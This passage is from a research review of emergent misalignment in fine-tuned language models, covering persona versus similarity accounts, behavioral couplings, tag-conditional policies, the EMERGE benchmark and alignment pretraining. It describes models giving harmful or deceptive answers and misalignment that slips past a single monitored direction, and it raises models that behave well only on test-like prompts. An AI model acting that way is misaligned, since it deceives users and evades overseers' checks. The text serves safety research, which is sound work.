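*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* gives the main evidence for the similarity account. The researchers studied 12 combinations of model and dataset, using six models with 14 to 32 billion weights and training data that contained insecure code or bad medical, financial or sports advice. They drew 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and collected answers to them from a model instructed to be evil. They kept the 822 prompts that received harmful answers, so that a harmful answer was possible for every test prompt.

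Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt was from the training prompts in the model's activations:

$$d(x)=1-\frac{h(x)\cdot\mu}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the activation at the last token of the prompt and μ is the average activation over the training prompts. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

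GPT-5.4 scored the harmfulness of each fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance from the training data, put them in groups of up to 20 and compared each group's distance with its average score. The Spearman correlation averaged −0.73 across the 12 combinations, so prompts closer to the training data tended to receive more harmful answers. The average was −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning, so the pattern was not simply due to nearby prompts drawing more harmful answers from any model.

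The researchers also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. For example, they turned bad medical advice about blood donation into a function that applied the same wrong rule, and turned insecure code into bad programming advice. Misalignment was on average 52.5% lower with the weaker format than with the stronger one. Advice, which is closer in form to the test questions, generally had the stronger effect.

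If one harmful persona caused every case, models trained on different datasets should change in roughly the same direction. Anna Soligo and colleagues found earlier that they did, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. The new results show that this agreement depends on the format.

| Starting model | Training datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
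| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

Removing a misalignment direction found in a model trained on different data can even increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. When the researchers removed its own misalignment direction from its activations, the rate fell to 1.3%, but when they instead removed the direction from the insecure-code model, it rose to 15.3%. A developer who monitors one "misalignment vector" could therefore miss misalignment from data in another format.

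### How far the distance predictor goes

The correlation of −0.73 is probably somewhat too strong. It comes from the layer that worked best for each combination, although the correlation also appeared in many other layers. Averaging the scores within groups removes noise, so distance would predict the harmfulness of a single answer less well. The judge's scores also correlated at only 0.60 with human ratings of 200 responses. Random errors in the scores would weaken the correlation with distance, but systematic errors could strengthen it, for example if the judge gave higher scores to answers to open-ended questions. Open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data in the three advice datasets, but not in the insecure-code dataset, so open-endedness can't explain the whole result.

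Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes to a prompt. The researchers added a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight original test questions, which barely changed the meaning but often made the answers much more or less harmful. The correlation with distance was between −0.06 and −0.12 in the three models tested. A direction fitted to the models' harmfulness scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. But fitting it requires scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so it can't be used to forecast the result beforehand.

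The persona account is compatible with most of these results if the persona depends on the prompt. A model might give the malicious character a large weight on questions that resemble its training data and a small one elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues against a persona that takes over on every prompt, by comparing fine-tuned models with models that were only told to be evil. On the full set of 2,000 prompts, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 for four models fine-tuned on insecure code and −0.08 for the same models with an evil system prompt instead. But the correlation with the evil prompt varied widely between models. It was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, almost the same as Olmo's −0.65 after fine-tuning. An evil persona can therefore produce the distance pattern in at least one model.

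The distance also doesn't depend on the training responses. If a developer replaced every insecure answer with a secure one but kept the prompts, each test prompt's distance would stay the same, but the broad misalignment would disappear. Distance can therefore help predict where a change will appear, but not what the change will be. For that, a forecaster has to look at the responses, for example by asking what sort of character would write them.

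Fine-tuned and role-playing models may also differ in how firmly they stand by their claims. *When role playing do models believe what they say* reports that emergently misaligned models stood by false claims about half the time when a user challenged them. In one example, a role-playing model challenged in the same way withdrew its claims about the aether, an abandoned idea in physics.

### Behaviours that documents link together

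The persona account predicts that a model will connect two behaviours if it has read about a character who has both. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Couplings* by inventing characters. One was Ducky, who explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Another was Quanquer, an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity.

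The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on 1,000 documents about a character, such as encyclopedia entries and extracts from novels, mixed with ordinary web text. After this training, the models showed neither of the character's two behaviours. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the behaviours, such as explaining science like a rubber duck. The other behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of responses to questions designed to elicit it. Without the documents, the same fine-tuning never produced it.

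The effect was fairly specific. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on a related behaviour that the documents didn't mention, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, the hidden behaviour appeared at most 10% of the time. But some of this specificity may have come directly from the documents. The instructions for writing the documents about a third character, who loves owls and acacia trees, included the statement that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree.

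Links can also form a chain. The researchers added documents about a new character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style then made the model recommend whisky in 64% of responses, although no document mentioned both the style and the drink. Someone searching the data for the source of this behavior would have to connect two sets of documents and a fine-tuning dataset that contains nothing about whisky.

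This is good causal evidence that the text a model was trained on can determine which side effects it develops. It doesn't rule out the similarity account, because the documents may have worked by making the model represent the two behaviours as more alike. The experiments also used strongly worded documents about invented characters, so they don't show how often ordinary pretraining text creates such links.

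This result means that a forecaster can't always predict the effects of fine-tuning from the dataset and the model's current behaviour, because two models that behave identically could react differently to the same data. Prompting may reveal some of these effects with less compute than fine-tuning. When Hahm and colleagues instructed the model to show the first behaviour, the second appeared about half the time. A developer could therefore prompt a model to behave as the training examples do and then ask it about unrelated subjects. This test wouldn't find every side effect, since examples of insecure code in a prompt did not reproduce the misalignment that fine-tuning caused.

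### Skill that depends on a tag

Training can also switch a model between behaviours it already has. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built small models to show this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), which follows an earlier ICLR workshop version, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters. Alice answers school science questions correctly when they are tagged "Distribution: A" and refuses when they are tagged "Distribution: B". Bob does the reverse. After this stage, the model responded as each character about half the time.

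The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions with tag A. The model learned to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions with tag A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions with tag B. Training on tag B had the opposite effect. The results were averages over five random seeds. The same pattern appeared in other models, and when the researchers replaced the tags with two different sets of questions.

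A simplified model explains the result. Suppose the model's responses are a weighted mixture of fixed characters,

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

and training changes only the weights. If $r_i$ is character *i*'s average reward on the training questions and $\bar r$ is the average for the whole mixture, gradient ascent changes $\eta_i$ at the rate

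$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Suppose Alice and Bob each start with a weight $\eta$ of 0.5. On questions with tag A, Alice earns an average reward of 0.6 and Bob earns 0. The mixture's average is 0.3, so Alice's weight rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. The calculation doesn't depend on how either character handles questions with tag B, so the model can lose all its accuracy on those questions without any effect on its reward.

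The experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues shows that a persona is not the same as a general trait. Training selected one character, as the persona account describes, but that character was helpful in one context and useless in another. The researchers deliberately built the dependence on the tag into the model, so the experiment doesn't show how common such behaviour is. If a model had learned to behave well only on prompts that look like a safety test, more training on such prompts could reinforce the difference between its behaviour on those prompts and on others.

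### Trait vectors and the active persona

Changes of persona also create a problem for forecasts based on trait vectors, because researchers normally extract these vectors while the model is acting as the Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 conference paper, extracted vectors for the same traits while the model played other characters. The vectors differed between characters, and these differences were associated with changes in how well the vectors could detect or steer the trait. A vector that works well on the original model may therefore become less reliable if fine-tuning changes the model's persona, which is when a developer most needs it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that early vectors could still steer the finished assistant, but they didn't test models that fine-tuning had made misaligned.

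Some directions work across characters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction for preferences found using the Assistant alone. When a model chose between two tasks under six personas, steering with this direction raised the probability of choosing the steered task from about 5% to about 95% on average. But on open-ended prompts, the same direction could make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. Reliable control over multiple-choice answers is therefore weak evidence that a direction has the same meaning in free conversation.

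### An effect of response length

Even a large change in a model's behavior on unrelated prompts may have a simpler cause than a change of character. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage caused emergent misalignment. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove it permanently, since the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

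But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers rewrote them to a similar length, most of the apparent cure disappeared and the model became misaligned again in the third stage. They don't explain why length mattered. Perhaps the longer answers trained the model more because they contained more text.

This result comes from one model and the usual eight questions. It also raises a doubt about Wang and colleagues' finding that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment GPT-4o learned from insecure code. Nobody has shown that length explains their result, but a developer who wants to rely on such a repair should first match the length of the examples.

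Rao and colleagues also looked for a sign of the change inside the model. Earlier researchers had seen the direction of the LoRA update turn sharply as misalignment appeared. In the new experiment, a similar turn occurred at about step 200 of the first stage, but it did not happen when the behaviour changed and did not recur in later stages.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The usual measure of emergent misalignment combines everything from praise for dictators to dangerous medical advice into one rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hostility to humans. It leaves out items on the same subject as the model's training data, so that a model trained on insecure code doesn't get a higher score for writing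 malware.

If $r_b$ is how often the original model shows behaviour *b* and $r'_b$ is how often the fine-tuned model does, the shift is

$$\Delta_b=\frac{r'_b-r_b}{1-r_b}$$

The denominator is the room left for the behaviour to increase. A rise of 25 percentage points gives a shift of 0.5 if it starts from 50%, but only 0.25 if it starts from 0%. This matters for deception because the original models already showed it 46% to 70% of the time.

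The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, giving 104 models, and asked each of these the original eight questions. The rate on those questions was a good guide to the average shift (Spearman correlation 0.84) but a poorer guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, the median gap on the behaviour where the two models differed most was 0.28, four times what random variation in the test items would produce. The rate left about 40% of the variation in the models' profiles unexplained.

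The eight questions may often have missed the change. So many exact ties among 104 models suggest that a large share had a rate of zero. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18, and training on one set of wrong mathematics raised deception by 0.31. Both gave a rate of zero on the eight questions, so a developer who relied on these usual questions would have concluded that both datasets were safe.

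Other changes can distort the shifts. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift, 0.57, but its scores on ability tests also fell by nearly 7 percentage points, so some of its false answers may reflect confusion instead of dishonesty. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because its unusual design limited LoRA's effect. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much the profiles would vary between runs. They also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no shift. This makes it unlikely that the test prompts or fine-tuning in general caused the misalignment.

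### Effects that last through later training

A forecast about one training stage is incomplete, because a trait that disappears in the next stage may not matter to users. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) followed an effect from pretraining through SFT and DPO. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, changing only what the data contained about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

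To test the models, the researchers wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. They generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 of these scenarios and held back the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios used for the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
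| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% on the held-back scenarios is the best evidence that the model learned more than the answers to particular situations. The other figures are harder to interpret, because a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time. The original 45% may reflect a small model's uncertainty as much as any tendency to pick misaligned actions, and the rise to 51% could mean that the model moved closer to guessing.

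All four versions then went through the same SFT and DPO, and the benefit persisted. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the version with ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the version with documents about aligned AI 9% of the time. Adding the documents only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens worked nearly as well as including them throughout the 500 billion tokens of pretraining, with misalignment rates after post-training of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively.

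After post-training, the version trained on documents about misaligned AI was *less* misaligned than the version trained on ordinary data. The base models had ranked the other way, so a forecast that assumed their order would stay the same would have been wrong. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

Documents about aligned AI also did not prevent emergent misalignment in the models. This result may still fit the persona account. On that account, the documents should make a malicious character less likely at the start, so the model should need more evidence to adopt it, but the extra evidence could be very small. In the earlier calculation, making the malicious character ten times rarer at the start would delay the change by less than one training example.

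These were single training runs, and every test question offered two fixed choices. The models were also too small for realistic tests in which they act over many steps. The study shows that a preference can persist through later training, but it doesn't establish how the models would behave on real tasks.

### Testing for a trait

If a dataset is predicted to make a model sycophantic, a developer could begin to test whether the change is a general trait by using prompts on subjects absent from the data. Intuition is a poor guide to which prompts are unrelated, so it would be better to measure each prompt's distance from the training data in the original model's activations and include some that are far away. The developer should also train a control model on the same training prompts with candid answers. If sycophancy rises only on prompts near the training data, the model has learned a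 narrow habit rather than a general trait. Goodfire's R² of 0.9 doesn't show whether a change is general, because it was measured on prompts from the training dataset.

The same questions should then appear in ordinary chat, inside a coding task, with and without a system prompt, and in several wordings. The effect can vary in strength, but it should exceed the control's in every format users are likely to choose. Multiple-choice scores, such as those in AlignmentForecastBench, cover only one format. A behaviour that depends on a rare tag isn't a general trait, though it may still be dangerous.

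Several measures are necessary because "sycophantic" can mean praising a bad poem, agreeing with a false statement or abandoning a correct answer under pressure. If only the praise increases, a forecast of more sycophancy would be too broad, though a forecast of more praise would be accurate. The measures should also be able to change independently, unlike many of the 265 values in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, which rose and fell with refusals. Checking response length and coherence, and the model's general ability, helps rule out other explanations.

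One training run can't show how reliably a dataset produces the change. If the effect appears in all of *n* independent runs, the 95% lower limit on how often it would appear in future runs is

$$p_{min}=0.05^{1/n}$$

The limit is only 37% with three successes out of three, and 74% with ten out of ten. Repeating the training with a new random seed tests whether the result depends on chance in training. Using a new sample from the same source also tests whether it depends on a few unusual examples. Using a different starting model tests whether the dataset would have a similar effect on other models.

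Finally, the developer should repeat these measurements after each remaining stage of training, with the data and system prompt planned for the released model. The controls need to go through the same stages, because later training may change them too.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code caused a change that meets enough of these standards to count as broad, but the size of the change depended on the format, and a small amount of harmless training apparently removed it. There is therefore good support for predicting more harmful answers to open-ended questions immediately after fine-tuning, but predicting that insecure code would make GPT-4o "evil" would be an overstatement.
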